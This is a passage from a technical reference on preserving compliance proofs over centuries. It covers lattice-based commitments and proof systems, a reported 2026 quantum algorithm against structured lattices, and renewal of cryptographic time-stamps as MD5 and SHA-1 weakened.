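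In a compliance system, the danger depends on who writes the checking program. If a regulator writes it and the company supplies only the record, a forger has nowhere to hide the trick. If the company supplies its own "optimized" version, an inspector would have to read it to look for the trick. Legitimate checking programs usually compute hashes too, to compare the training data with the published fingerprints. A regulator could therefore require one hash function for the fingerprints and a different one for the Fiat–Shamir step. Any trace of the second function in the program would then be a warning sign, though a determined programmer might still disguise it.

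## Anthropic's 2026 algorithm for structured lattices and what it means for lattice-based proofs

Lattice-based proofs use neither elliptic curves nor large hash trees. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that finds short vectors in some structured lattices much faster, in theory, than any earlier method. The attack is far from practical at the sizes in use today, but it exploits the same algebraic symmetry that keeps lattice-based proofs small. An archive has to decide how much to rely on that symmetry for proofs that must be trusted for several centuries.

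### Short vectors and Ajtai's commitment

A *lattice* is the set of points you can reach from the origin by adding integer multiples of some basis vectors. In two dimensions it looks like a regular grid, and the point closest to the origin is easy to spot. When the lattice has a thousand dimensions and the basis vectors are long and nearly parallel, the best practical attacks need exponential time to find a short vector, meaning a point close to the origin.

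Cryptographers usually define their lattices by equations. Let A be a random matrix with entries modulo q. The integer vectors z with Az = 0 modulo q form a lattice, because the sum of two solutions is another solution. The *Short Integer Solution problem* (SIS), which Miklós Ajtai introduced in 1996, is to find a nonzero vector in this lattice of length at most β.

Ajtai's problem leads directly to a commitment. A company writes its record as a vector s of small numbers and publishes c = As modulo q. To open the commitment it shows s, and the inspector recomputes c and checks that s is short. In a toy version with q = 101, let A be the single row

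A = (28, 58, 71, 16).

Suppose a data set has four examples and the second and third are restricted, giving the flags s = (0, 1, 1, 0). The commitment is 58 + 71 = 129, which is 28 modulo 101. But the flags (1, 0, 0, 0) also give 28, so a company that noticed this could later claim that only one example was restricted. Subtracting the second set of flags from the first gives (−1, 1, 1, 0), and −28 + 58 + 71 = 101, which is 0 modulo 101.

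The same subtraction works at any size. If As = c and As′ = c, then A(s − s′) = 0. If both openings have length at most B, their difference has length at most 2B, so anyone who can open a commitment in two ways has solved SIS with β = 2B. The length limit is essential because long solutions are easy to find, such as (58, −28, 0, 0) for the toy equation. The inspector has to reject openings with entries of that size.

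The product As alone does not hide the record, because an outsider could try all 16 sets of flags. The company therefore adds the product of a second random matrix and a random vector with small entries. If that vector has enough entries, the commitment hides the record from any adversary. Designers often use fewer entries, so the commitment hides the record only from adversaries who cannot solve *Learning With Errors* (LWE), the problem of recovering s from A and b = As + e modulo q when e is a vector of small unknown errors.

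### Modules, linearity and folding

A plain random matrix for a large record would have billions of entries. A *module lattice* replaces each number with a polynomial of n coefficients, multiplied under the rule Xⁿ = −1. If n is a power of two, these polynomials form a *power-of-two cyclotomic ring* of degree n. Each polynomial in A then stands for an n × n block of numbers. With n = 64, a block takes 64 numbers to describe instead of 4,096, and fast Fourier methods multiply by it in roughly 64 × 6 steps instead of 64 × 64. The *rank* k is the number of polynomials in a vector. A vector of 1,024 numbers has k = 16 when n = 64, k = 4 when n = 256, and k = 1 when n = 1,024.

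This saving adds a symmetry to the lattice. If the lattice contains a vector v, it also contains Xv, X²v and so on. For n = 4, repeatedly multiplying 1 + 2X by X gives X + 2X², X² + 2X³ and −2 + X³. All four vectors have the same length, so an attacker who finds one short vector in a module lattice gets n of them, while in an unstructured lattice the attacker gets only that vector and its multiples.

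The commitments are also linear, which is useful in proof systems. If c₁ = As₁ and c₂ = As₂, then c₁ + rc₂ is a commitment to s₁ + rs₂. In the toy example, let s₁ = (0, 1, 1, 0) with c₁ = 28, and s₂ = (1, 0, 0, 1) with c₂ = 44. For r = 2, the combined record is (2, 1, 1, 2), and multiplying it by A gives 217, which is 15 modulo 101. The inspector can get the same 15 from 28 + 2 × 44 = 116 without seeing either record. Hash trees lack this property because the hash of a sum has no useful relation to the hashes of its parts.

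*Folding* schemes use this to replace two claims about records with one claim about their random combination, and they repeat the step until only a small claim remains. The entries grow each time, from at most 1 to at most 2 in the example. If they grew without limit, the opening would no longer be short and binding would fail, so between rounds the prover splits large entries into small digits and proves that the digits are in range.

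The random factor r must be short and must come from a set too large for a cheater to guess. Polynomials can meet both conditions, but ordinary whole numbers cannot. LaBRADOR, a system that Ward Beullens and Gregor Seiler presented in 2022, uses polynomials with 64 coefficients, of which 23 are 0, 31 are 1 or −1, and 10 are 2 or −2. There are more than 2¹²⁸ of these polynomials, and all are short.

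### From LaBRADOR to Lattice Jolt

LaBRADOR proved a program of about a million constraints in 58 kilobytes, roughly a tenth of what earlier quantum-resistant systems needed, but checking time grew in proportion to the size of the program. Greyhound, published by Ngoc Khanh Nguyen and Seiler in 2024, is a polynomial commitment in which the inspector's work grows only with the square root of the polynomial's length. It uses LaBRADOR to compress the messages. An opening for a polynomial with about a billion coefficients takes 53 kilobytes.

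LatticeFold, by Dan Boneh and Binyi Chen, brought folding to lattices in the same year, and its 2025 successor made the prover five to ten times faster. Neo, by Wilson Nguyen and Srinath Setty, made the computation needed to commit to a value depend on how many bits the value has, which suits records full of yes-or-no flags.

Lattice Jolt, the a16z crypto system with proofs under 100 kilobytes, builds on such tools. Its performance figures come from its own developers, who work for an investment firm with a large stake in blockchain companies. An archive should have someone else reproduce the figures. It should also ask for the exact ring, rank and length bound, which matter more because of Anthropic's algorithm.

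### How Anthropic's algorithm works

An internal research version of Claude found the results, which Anthropic released as four papers with computer-checked proofs. *人类最强加密防线被破解？* (每日天使, 2026), a Chinese newsletter article, counts 541 pages and 132 main theorems and reports that AI models also wrote the formal proofs in Lean. Lean confirms that each formal theorem follows from its definitions. Readers still have to judge whether the formal theorem matches the paper's claim, much as Google's readers had to judge whether the circuit checker enforced the intended rule.

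The 283-page main paper is about module lattices of small rank over power-of-two cyclotomic rings. Its central tool is the *canonical filtration*, a unique chain of sublattices that begins with the densest part of a lattice and adds sparser layers. For example, in the grid generated by (1, 0) and (0, 100), the densest part is the horizontal row of points one unit apart.

Someone attacking Module-LWE can build a lattice in which the secret and the errors together form one unusually short vector v. The vectors v, Xv, X²v and so on are equally short, so the n-dimensional layer they span is the densest in the lattice. Finding this layer reveals the secret. According to 每日天使, the quantum computer repeatedly draws points from the *dual* lattice, a companion lattice that encodes the spacing of the original. An ordinary computer uses these points to rebuild the chain one layer at a time, and a fast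 test confirms the result.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group gives the running time as about

n^(poly(k) · log n),

where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank. For a fixed rank this is n^(O(log n)), which is *quasi-polynomial*, slower than any polynomial but far faster than exponential. When the degree doubles from 256 to 512, the exponent of an exponential attack roughly doubles too, whereas (log₂ n)² rises only from 64 to 81.

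The rank has the opposite effect. As a deliberately generous simplification, suppose that poly(k) is just k and ignore all constants, so that the attack takes 2 to the power k(log₂ n)² steps. Four ways to arrange 1,024 numbers then compare as follows:

| Ring degree n | Rank k | Exponent k(log₂ n)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 100 |
| 256 | 4 | 256 |
| 64 | 16 | 576 |
| 16 | 64 | 1,024 |

ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the American standards for key exchange and signatures, both use module lattices. For ML-KEM-512, with n = 256 and k = 2, the simplified formula gives 2¹²⁸, but the attack would actually take much more computation. The Cryptography Incident Review Group used AI models to optimize the attack and found that, even on assumptions that favour the attacker, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few. The newsletter 每日天使 reports that some of the algorithm's sampling steps for ML-KEM-512 involve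 lattices of more than 2¹⁰⁴⁰⁰ dimensions, so nobody could write down even one vector. It also cites an estimate by the network company Cloudflare that the attack would need at least billions of logical qubits, while Google's circuit for breaking elliptic curves needs fewer than 1,200.

### Why long-term confidence fell

*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that, until November, the most practical attacks treated a structured lattice as generic. Designers could cite this as evidence that the symmetry did not help attackers. Anthropic's theorem shows that it does help a quantum attacker once the degree is large enough. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that Anthropic described its own "long-term confidence" in ML-KEM and ML-DSA as lower.

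Both standards keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by raising k, which makes the attack require more computation. FN-DSA, a lattice-based signature scheme, instead raises the degree from 512 to 1,024, so its stronger setting gains less against this type of attack. Ryan expects no practical danger to any of the three at present.

Before the paper was out, Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing theorist at the University of Texas, concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) that Module-LWE and its rank-one case, Ring-LWE, could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. Years earlier, he had asked colleagues why they did not simply accept larger keys in exchange for less structure, and he never got an answer that satisfied him. After reading the paper, he added a qualification, which Tsai reproduces, that the algorithm's complexity is also exponential in a polynomial of the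 rank, so the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can improve that part.

According to a paraphrase by 每日天使, Chris Peikert, a lattice cryptographer in the Cryptography Incident Review Group, finds the gap between the theoretical speed-up and the resources needed at real sizes unsettling and largely new to cryptography. The group expects improvements to the attack in the near future but does not know whether they will reduce the resources needed to break real systems. It advises users to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, choose the highest security level they can support, and combine schemes with different mathematical foundations.

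Aaronson and the Review Group disagree less than their tone suggests. Aaronson's first verdict was about whether the problems should be called hard as the degree grows, while the group's was about the sizes people use. A browser maker can rely on the group's verdict because it can replace the algorithm in an update. An archive should give more weight to Aaronson's, because a proof issued today keeps its degree and rank forever, while attackers have centuries to improve the method.

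### The evidence for unstructured lattices

Anthropic's other three papers give *reductions*, proofs that a method for solving one problem would also solve another. Reductions matter to cryptographers because keys and commitments come from random lattices, and problems might be easier to solve on a random lattice than on the hardest one. Ajtai showed in 1996 that anyone who can solve random SIS problems can also find a full set of fairly short independent vectors in *every* lattice of a somewhat smaller dimension.

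One of the new papers extends this link to the most basic task, finding a single nonzero vector that is nearly as short as possible. A working attack on random SIS would give an algorithm for that task too, so the hardness of one more worst-case problem now supports the security of an unstructured Ajtai commitment. Another paper concerns the *dual attack* on LWE, in which the attacker finds a short z with zA = 0. Multiplying b = As + e by z removes the secret and leaves z · e, which is small, whereas a random b would give a value spread evenly over the whole range. The paper proves a converse and shows that LWE with little noise is equivalent, for quantum computers, to finding short independent vectors. The last paper builds public-key encryption whose security follows from the difficulty of estimating the shortest vector's length to within a factor of roughly the dimension. Its security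 proof needs no quantum computer.

Anthropic also found no better quantum attack on mainstream unstructured systems and no better classical attack on mainstream systems, structured or unstructured. The Cryptography Incident Review Group regards the results as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. A failed search is weaker evidence than a theorem, but this one is still informative because the same model had just found a substantial attack on structured lattices.

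A designer cannot use a reduction to decide how large to make a matrix. In *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (2026), an August episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, Peikert explained that such a proof might turn a lattice of dimension N into a random problem of dimension 10N and also weaken the bound on the length of the vectors. He was discussing results from that summer. An OpenAI model had proved that finding a lattice point nearly closest to a given target is NP-hard, even if the point may be N^(1/400) times as far away as the closest one. Within days, others had used AI models to raise this factor almost to the square root of N. Cryptography depends on factors of about N or more, where NP-hardness is very unlikely, so Peikert took the result only as informal grounds for more confidence in related problems.

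*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives a classical algorithm that solves unstructured LWE with h unknowns in 2^(Θ(h/ln ln h)) steps, for certain sizes of modulus and error. It builds on a 2025 algorithm by Léo Ducas, Lynn Engelberts and Johanna Loyer that solves a version of SIS in similar time. The improvement over exponential time grows extremely slowly, since ln ln h is about 1.9 for a thousand unknowns and 2.6 for a million. The constant hidden by the Θ matters more than either value.

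Structured lattices face a comparable problem from ordinary computers. Several researchers have applied the methods behind the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to them. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), an exposition ChatGPT wrote under Nigel Smart's prompting, derives such an attack on Ring-LWE with binary secrets and finds that its enormous fixed overhead rules out any advantage at concrete sizes. Unstructured lattices are therefore safer, but only because one quantum attack on structured lattices is not known to work on them and because they have a few stronger reductions.

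### Rings, ranks and length bounds in proof systems

Most public discussion of Anthropic's result concerned ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Lattice-based proofs rely on related problems but use different parameters, which mostly favours them.

LaBRADOR and Greyhound work in the power-of-two cyclotomic ring of degree 64, so the theorem covers their kind of ring. One of Neo's recommended rings has degree 54, which is not a power of two, so it falls outside the theorem as the Review Group describes it. This offers limited reassurance, because that ring has its own symmetries and somebody may extend the method to it.

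Rank is a stronger obstacle for the attacker. The solutions of Az = 0 form a module lattice whose rank is the number of columns in A, and an attacker can lower it by ignoring some of the columns. It must stay above the number of rows, however, because otherwise a random A usually has no useful short solutions. Suppose the commitment has 16 rows of polynomials with n = 64 and q = 2³². If the attacker keeps k columns, the shortest solution has a length of about

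√(64k/17) · q^(16/k).

For k = 32 this is about 2¹⁹·⁵, and for k = 64 it is about 2¹². Suppose breaking the commitment requires a vector of length at most 2²⁰. An attacker who can find almost the shortest vector then needs a rank of about 32, while one whose vectors are 250 times longer than the shortest needs about 64. ML-KEM has ranks from 2 to 4. Even under the generous formula in the table, rank 32 at degree 64 gives an exponent of 32 × 36 = 1,152.

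A system that stays at degree 64 also has to raise its rank to become more secure. The theorem's quasi-polynomial growth applies when the degree grows and the rank stays fixed, so the algorithm has no advantage against such a system, even in theory. That would change if someone found a version whose running time grew slowly with the rank, the improvement Aaronson singled out.

A looser length bound can weaken this protection. An accepted lattice-based proof usually guarantees only that the company knew a somewhat longer vector than an honest company would use, because the extraction procedure subtracts several of the prover's answers from one another. Folding loosens the guarantee further. If the bound in the example had to rise from 2²⁰ to 2²⁸, an attacker able to find nearly shortest vectors would need a rank of only 21. A developer who loosens the bound to speed up the prover makes every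 known lattice attack easier.

A commitment that relies on Module-LWE to hide the record depends on the type of problem the algorithm targets. An archive can avoid this dependence by requiring commitments with enough randomness to hide the record from any adversary. This makes the random vector longer but doesn't change the size of the published commitment.

### The price of giving up structure

For encryption, the size increase from using an unstructured lattice is well known. FrodoKEM, an unstructured alternative to ML-KEM, needs about 19 kilobytes for a public key and ciphertext combined at its lowest security level, roughly 12 times the 1.6 kilobytes or so that ML-KEM-512 needs.

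An unstructured Ajtai commitment can be as short as a structured one. In the example above, the structured commitment contains 16 × 64 numbers of 32 bits, or 4,096 bytes, and an unstructured matrix with 1,024 rows produces a commitment of the same size. The unstructured matrix is 64 times larger, but a program can regenerate it from a short seed. Computing the commitment takes roughly ten times as many multiplications.

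The change affects the proof most, because the company can no longer use the short polynomials that made good random challenges. With ordinary integers, a simple protocol picks each multiplier as 0 or 1, so a cheater can guess it half the time. To bring the error down to 2⁻¹²⁸, the protocol has to repeat the combination 128 times and send a separate answer for each. If all of LaBRADOR's 58 kilobytes grew by that factor, the proof would take about 7.4 megabytes. This is only a rough estimate of the size after a straightforward conversion, and further compression could recover part of the increase.

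Most hash-based proofs are far smaller than that, so a regulator that distrusts structured lattices would do better to use a STARK at proved settings than a proof based on unstructured lattices. Structured lattices remain useful in a hybrid that pairs a STARK with a LaBRADOR-style proof. Together the two proofs would take a few hundred kilobytes, and a forger would need to fake both. They should use different hash functions, because lattice-based proofs also depend on a hash for the Fiat–Shamir step, and a single broken hash could otherwise defeat both.

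### Earlier alarms about lattices

Several earlier alarms about lattice problems ended differently from Anthropic's algorithm. *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024), posted on April 10, 2024, claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE with certain modulus-to-noise ratios. Combined with a known reduction, the algorithm would have found short vectors in all lattices, structured or not, to within a factor of about N^4.5. Aaronson, in *That IACR preprint*, called the paper a serious effort by a serious researcher, and the experts he consulted were not ready to judge it. Eight days after posting it, Yilei Chen acknowledged an error in the ninth step that he could not fix, and withdrew the claim.

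In August 2026 Daniel Simon claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the *dihedral coset problem*. The attacker must find a hidden shift, given many quantum states that each combine two numbers differing by that shift. Oded Regev had shown in 2002 that a suitable solution would solve certain lattice problems. Weiqiang Wen and Jinwei Zheng of Télécom Paris had just proved that Module-LWE is equivalent, for quantum computers, to a structured relative of the problem, which made Simon's claim seem a greater threat to the standards. According to the notes to the Security Cryptography Whatever episode, the alarm lasted about a week before a follow-up preprint with a no-go theorem appeared to refute the claim.

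Computer-checked proofs make the November result harder to dismiss than either of these. They also shorten the period in which an archive has to act without knowing whether a reported attack works. In Chen's case, an operator who immediately added a hash-based proof to each record would have used some computing time unnecessarily. Waiting until the claim had been checked would have done no harm, because Chen was wrong, but if he had been right, the operator would have added the proofs too late.

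In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented an attack, found with the model Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakened the signature scheme HAWK. HAWK was a candidate for American standardization until its team withdrew it (Wetmore, 2026, *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*). Its security depends on the difficulty of recognizing a simple grid disguised by a change of basis, which is a newer assumption than SIS. No production system used HAWK, and the attack does not break Ajtai's commitment. An archive should still check which lattice problem a scheme relies on, since "lattice-based" covers several problems with very different records of withstanding attack.

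Another attack directly concerned some early lattice-based SNARKs, which encode their proofs as LWE ciphertexts. Their security arguments relied on the assumption that anyone who produces a valid-looking b = As + e must know the secret s. In 2024 Thomas Debris-Alazard, Pouria Fallahpour and Damien Stehlé described a quantum algorithm that produces such a b without knowledge of s. In outline, the computer prepares a superposition over all secrets and errors, erases the part that holds the secret, and then measures b.

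Anthropic's algorithm removes the stated reason for believing that a quantum cheater cannot forge a proof in those systems. An archive that holds such proofs therefore no longer has an argument that they are sound, although the algorithm does not forge them and nobody has shown how to attack them. LaBRADOR and its relatives do not use this assumption. Their soundness arguments rely on SIS to show that a prover who can answer many different challenges must have a short record.

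A construction can also fail while its underlying lattice problem stays hard. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to search published schemes for mistakes and confirmed failures in eight. One is a lattice commitment that its maker can always open to any message. Another is a voting protocol in which a coerced voter can no longer hide how they voted. Larger matrices would not have prevented either failure. Lattice-based proof systems are only a few years old, and most have had much less scrutiny than ML-KEM. For the next decade or two, a design error of this kind is therefore probably a greater danger to a stored proof than Anthropic's algorithm.

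## Renewed time-stamps: how records outlived MD5 and SHA-1

An archive can keep using a proof after its cryptography has failed if it can show that the file existed before the failure. Cryptographic time-stamps provide that evidence, but they depend on hash functions, which can also fail, as two of the most widely used, MD5 and SHA-1, already have. A method from the early 1990s preserves a record's original date if someone applies it before the hash function behind the time-stamp fails.

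### The decline of MD5 and SHA-1

Ronald Rivest published MD5, which turns a message of any length into a 128-bit hash, in April 1992. *Updated Security Considerations for the MD5 Message-Digest and the HMAC-MD5 Algorithms* (Turner and Chen, 2011) traces its decline. In 1993 cryptographers found *pseudo-collisions* in its compression function, the routine that MD5 applies to each block of a message. These posed no direct danger, because the attacker also had to choose the routine's starting values, which MD5 fixes. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found two blocks that gave the same result from a single starting value of his choice. A Chinese team produced the first collisions for the full function in 2004, and by 2006 an ordinary notebook computer could find one in about a minute. The 2011 document, an official internet publication, ruled out MD5 for digital signatures.

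The American standards institute, NIST, specified the 160-bit function SHA-1 in 1995. Cryptographers announced a serious attack in 2005, and a year later NIST told federal agencies to use the newer SHA-2 family for signatures and time-stamps after 2010. The first public collision came in February 2017, when *Announcing the first SHA1 collision* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) presented two PDF files with different contents and the same hash. The search took about 2⁶³ SHA-1 computations, using 6,500 years of processor time and 110 years of graphics-processor time. Trying messages at random would have taken more than 100,000 times as much work.

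| | MD5 | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 1992 | 1995 |
| First theoretical weakness | 1993 | 2005 |
| First public collision | 2004 | 2017 |
| Official withdrawal | 2011, for signatures | After 2010 for new signatures and time-stamps in US agencies; by the end of 2030 for all protective uses |
| Time from first weakness to first collision | 11 years | 12 years |

Agencies that followed NIST's instructions had stopped making SHA-1 time-stamps six years before anyone demonstrated a collision, but many other organizations waited. *The First Collision for Full SHA-1* (2017) reports that SHA-1 was still widely used to sign documents and certificates, largely because a collision had seemed impractical for eleven years.

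An archive should not plan on a decade's warning next time. MD5 and SHA-1 declined before AI models were used in cryptanalysis, and the official warnings about elliptic curves came in December 2026, before anyone had published a practical attack.

### What a collision does to an old record

All these attacks find *collisions*, in which the attacker chooses both messages. The National Research Council's *Building an Electronic Records Archive at the National Archives and Records Administration* (2005) distinguishes this from a *preimage* attack, which finds a message that matches a given hash. Preimages are much harder to find. The best preimage attack on MD5 that Turner and Chen list takes 2¹²³·⁴ steps, only about 24 times fewer than the 2¹²⁸ needed to try messages at random.

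Suppose a company time-stamped the MD5 hash of a record in 1998. To substitute a different record now, a forger would have to match a hash they did not choose, and collision attacks don't help with that. Unless the company could already find collisions in 1998, its time-stamp still shows what the record contained.

A record from 2010 is less reliable. By then the company could have prepared two records with the same MD5 hash, one that obeyed the rule and one that broke it. It could have time-stamped the shared hash and later presented whichever record suited it. Researchers had already used this method to transfer a certificate authority's signature from a harmless certificate to a rogue one. Compliance archives are especially exposed because the company that makes a record may also have a reason to cheat.

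A hash function therefore becomes unsafe for new records once collisions are feasible, but it still protects records made before then until preimages are feasible too. MD5 collisions were feasible by 2004, but no feasible preimage attack on MD5 has been published.

NIST's rules came to reflect this difference. Its 2006 policy did not allow SHA-1 time-stamps after 2010, while the 2012 version let agencies check old ones but still told them not to make new ones (NIST, 2022). NIST will keep the SHA-1 specification available after 2030 for handling older records.

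Buldas and Laur (2006) showed that time-stamping can be secure even if the hash function that shortens the documents does not resist collisions. The function does not strictly need to resist *second preimages* either, where a forger finds another message with the same hash as a given one. To prevent backdating, it must be infeasible to publish a hash first and find a new document to fit it later. A company could still prepare two records with the same hash in advance, so a compliance archive still needs collision resistance.

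### Linked time-stamps

The simplest time-stamp is a hash and a date signed by an authority. Anyone who obtains the signing key can backdate any number of records. If the signature uses an elliptic curve, a large quantum computer could work out the key from public data.

In 1991 Stuart Haber and W. Scott Stornetta proposed linking all the time-stamps that a service issues. In simplified form, when the service receives its n-th hash yₙ at time tₙ, it computes

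Lₙ = h(tₙ, yₙ, Lₙ₋₁).

Each link depends on all the earlier ones, so a forger inserting a record between two old entries would have to change every later link, and customers would hold copies of many of them. The same paper proposed a second method, in which several users of the service date and sign each hash. The hash determines which users sign, so a customer cannot choose people willing to sign a false date.

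In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992), Bayer, Haber and Stornetta replaced the list with a hash tree like those in STARKs. Checking one entry among N then takes about log₂ N steps instead of up to N. They suggested printing the tree's root in a newspaper every day, because libraries in many places keep newspapers on microfilm.

According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, making its chain of hashes the longest-running. ESJ's *Protecting Data with a Digital Notary* (1999) reported that Surety was receiving about 600,000 fingerprints a week and publishing a combined fingerprint weekly in the *New York Times*. In a tree of that size, a customer needs only 20 hashes to connect a record to the printed value.

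The printed value shows that a record is no newer than the newspaper. Bayer and colleagues explain that a record must contain something nobody could have predicted before a certain date to show that it is no older than that date. A regulator could require each compliance proof to include the latest printed value, which would stop companies from preparing proofs long in advance.

Surety's fingerprints combined a 128-bit hash with a 160-bit hash, the lengths of MD5 and SHA-1. If one function fails, the other can still protect the record, but such a pair resists collisions less well than its 288 bits suggest. Antoine Joux showed in 2004 how to exploit this. An attacker finds 64 SHA-1 collisions in a row, each between two interchangeable pieces of a message. Choosing one piece at each step gives 2⁶⁴ messages with the same SHA-1 hash, and two of them probably also share an MD5 hash. At 2⁶³ steps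 per collision, the attack takes about 2⁶⁹ steps, 64 times as many as for SHA-1 alone, whereas an ideal 288-bit function would require 2¹⁴⁴.

### Renewing a time-stamp

Let D be a record and C₁ its time-stamp. Bayer and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. At time t₁, the owner obtains C₁ on D.
2. The owner watches for weaknesses in the scheme behind the latest time-stamp, Cᵢ.
3. Before that scheme's break date bᵢ, the owner chooses a stronger scheme and obtains a new time-stamp, Cᵢ₊₁, on the record together with all its earlier time-stamps, (D, C₁, …, Cᵢ).
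4. The owner keeps D, every time-stamp, and whatever a later reader will need to check them.

Suppose a reader receives a chain of n time-stamps while the newest scheme is still secure, and every renewal met its deadline, so that tᵢ₊₁ < bᵢ for each i. We can prove by induction that the whole chain is genuine, starting from the newest time-stamp, Cₙ, which must be genuine because nobody can forge under its scheme yet.

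Suppose that Cᵢ₊₁ is genuine. Then D and the time-stamps up to Cᵢ existed at time tᵢ₊₁. Cᵢ is also genuine, because nobody could forge it before bᵢ, and tᵢ₊₁ is earlier than bᵢ. Repeating this step shows that C₁ is genuine, so D existed at time t₁. If t₁ is earlier than the break date of the proof system, the reader can also trust the compliance proof in D.

Haber and Stornetta's 1991 paper suggested renewing only the certificate, a mistake that Bayer and colleagues corrected. The original certificate, C₁, identifies the record D only by its old hash. If someone later finds another record with the same hash, C₁ and all its renewals fit that record equally well.

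Al-Riyami and Mitchell, in *Renewing Cryptographic Timestamps*, found a related flaw in the version that Haber and Stornetta patented in 1994. Its first time-stamp covers a message M together with extra data X, such as the author's details, but the renewal covers only C₁ and M. An attacker can obtain an honest C₁ and then request a renewal for C₁ and a different message, M′. The service sees only a hash and notices nothing. If preimages for the old function later become feasible, the attacker looks for extra data X* such that

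h(M′ ‖ X*) = h(M ‖ X),

where ‖ means joining two strings. The chain then appears to date M′ to t₁.

The remedy is to hash the same string every time. A compliance archive should therefore fix one bundle, containing the statement, the commitments, the proof and the checking program, and hash the whole bundle at every renewal. Al-Riyami and Mitchell also recommend stating the hash function and the length of the data in each request. This prevents anyone from passing off a hash from a weaker function and gives a forger less freedom to add filler data.

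### The two procedures of RFC 4998

*Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) made renewal an internet standard, RFC 4998. An archive hashes many files into one tree and obtains a single time-stamp on the root. Each file's *evidence record* holds the time-stamp and the hashes that connect the file to the root, so deleting one file does not affect the evidence for the others. An archive can also treat several files as a group, such as the parts of a compliance bundle.

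An archive uses *time-stamp renewal* when the authority's signature is about to lose its value because the algorithm is weakening or a certificate is expiring. The archive hashes the old time-stamp and obtains a new one on the result, without needing the original files. If one tree covers a million proofs, the archive renews only one time-stamp.

*Hash-tree renewal* is for a weakening hash function. Renewing only the time-stamp would not help here, because a forger could attach a different file to the old tree. The archive must read every file again. For a file d with existing time-stamps A, it chooses a new hash function H, computes

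H(H(d) ‖ H(A)),

and builds a new tree from the results. For a million hash-based proofs of 250 kilobytes each, this means reading 250 gigabytes, which one computer can hash in minutes. It is more difficult if the files are on tapes in a vault.

An archive cannot rehash a file it never received, such as the private training record behind a compliance proof. Renewing the time-stamp preserves the date of the company's published commitment but doesn't strengthen the commitment. The company must therefore commit to the original record again, under a newer hash function, before the old commitment stops being binding.

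Bouncy Castle's *Class ERSEvidenceRecord* documents one programming library that implements both procedures. A reader who checks an evidence record must confirm that each time-stamp was valid when the next one was made, and that each hash function was still secure when the next one replaced it. To do this, the reader needs to know when each algorithm was broken. RFC 4998 has a field for such information, with "SHA1 valid until 2010" as an example, but no time-stamp protects the field, so the reader has to confirm the dates from another source.

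### One proof and three hash functions

This reference opened with a compliance proof from 2030 whose proof system breaks in 2045. Suppose an archive protects the bundle D with three generations of hash function, H₁, H₂ and H₃, and a historian reads D in 2130. H₁ and H₂ each count as broken from the date when finding preimages becomes feasible.

| Year | Every renewal on time | First renewal five years late |
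|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Archive obtains C₁ on D with H₁ | Same |
| 2045 | Proof system breaks | Same |
| 2065 | Archive obtains C₂ on (D, C₁) with H₂ | No renewal |
| 2070 | H₁ breaks | Same |
| 2075 | No action needed | Archive obtains C₂ on (D, C₁) with H₂ |
| 2100 | Archive obtains C₃ on (D, C₁, C₂) with H₃ | Same |
| 2110 | H₂ breaks | Same |
| 2130 | Historian can date D to 2030 | Historian can date D only to 2075 |

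If every renewal is on time, the historian starts with C₃, which is genuine because H₃ still holds. C₃ shows that C₂ existed in 2100, ten years before anyone could forge it. C₂ shows that C₁ existed in 2065, five years before H₁ broke. D therefore dates from 2030, fifteen years before the proof system failed, and the historian can trust the proof.

If the first renewal is late, C₂ shows only that D and C₁ existed in 2075. Between 2070 and 2075, a forger could have made a false proof and added filler until its hash matched the one in a genuine time-stamp from 2030. Later renewals can't restore the 2030 date, so the earliest date the historian can rely on is 2075. That is thirty years after the proof system broke, which makes the proof almost worthless as evidence.

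The same delay would do less harm if the proof system had lasted until 2080. The historian could not confirm that D was from 2030, but would know that it existed five years before anyone could forge the proof. An archive that cannot renew everything before a deadline should therefore first renew proofs whose own cryptography has already failed, because they depend entirely on their dates.

If collisions were the only attack to become feasible in 2070, a late renewal would not endanger the bundle from 2030. Only the records that companies time-stamped with H₁ between 2070 and 2075 would be in doubt, because each might have the same hash as a different record. For the same reason, an archive that waited until 2009 to rehash its MD5 records from the 1990s probably lost little. It could have acted much sooner, since SHA-1 was available nine years before the first public MD5 collision. SHA-2 was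 likewise available about sixteen years before the first SHA-1 collision.

### What the security proofs assume

Renewal was in use for years before anyone analysed it fully. In *Long-Term Protection of Integrity and Confidentiality*, Geihs (2018) gave the first formal security proofs for several schemes based on Bayer and colleagues' idea. Earlier definitions of security assumed an attacker with a fixed amount of computing power. Geihs's model includes a clock, limits how much the attacker can compute by each date, and accounts for new kinds of machine, such as quantum computers, becoming available over time.

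The forger's chance of success against time-stamps that rely on signatures is at most the sum of the chances of breaking each time-stamping service while it is in use. With 2¹⁶ services and a chance of 2⁻¹²⁸ for each, the total is at most 2⁻¹¹².

Schemes that publish hashes in a public repository, such as a newspaper, are harder to analyse. *Long-Term Secure Time-Stamping using Preimage-Aware Hash Functions* (Buldas, Geihs and Buchmann, 2017) studies this case. A security proof has to show that anyone who cheats the historian in 2130 must have broken H₁ before 2070. But a forger could publish a hash in 2030 and reveal the matching record only in 2130, so there may be no collision to point to in 2070. The proof therefore needs a stronger assumption, *preimage awareness*, which means that anyone who publishes a valid hash must already know the data behind it, in the sense that an extraction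 procedure could recover the data from the publisher's earlier hash computations. Knowledge soundness for SNARKs is defined in a similar way.

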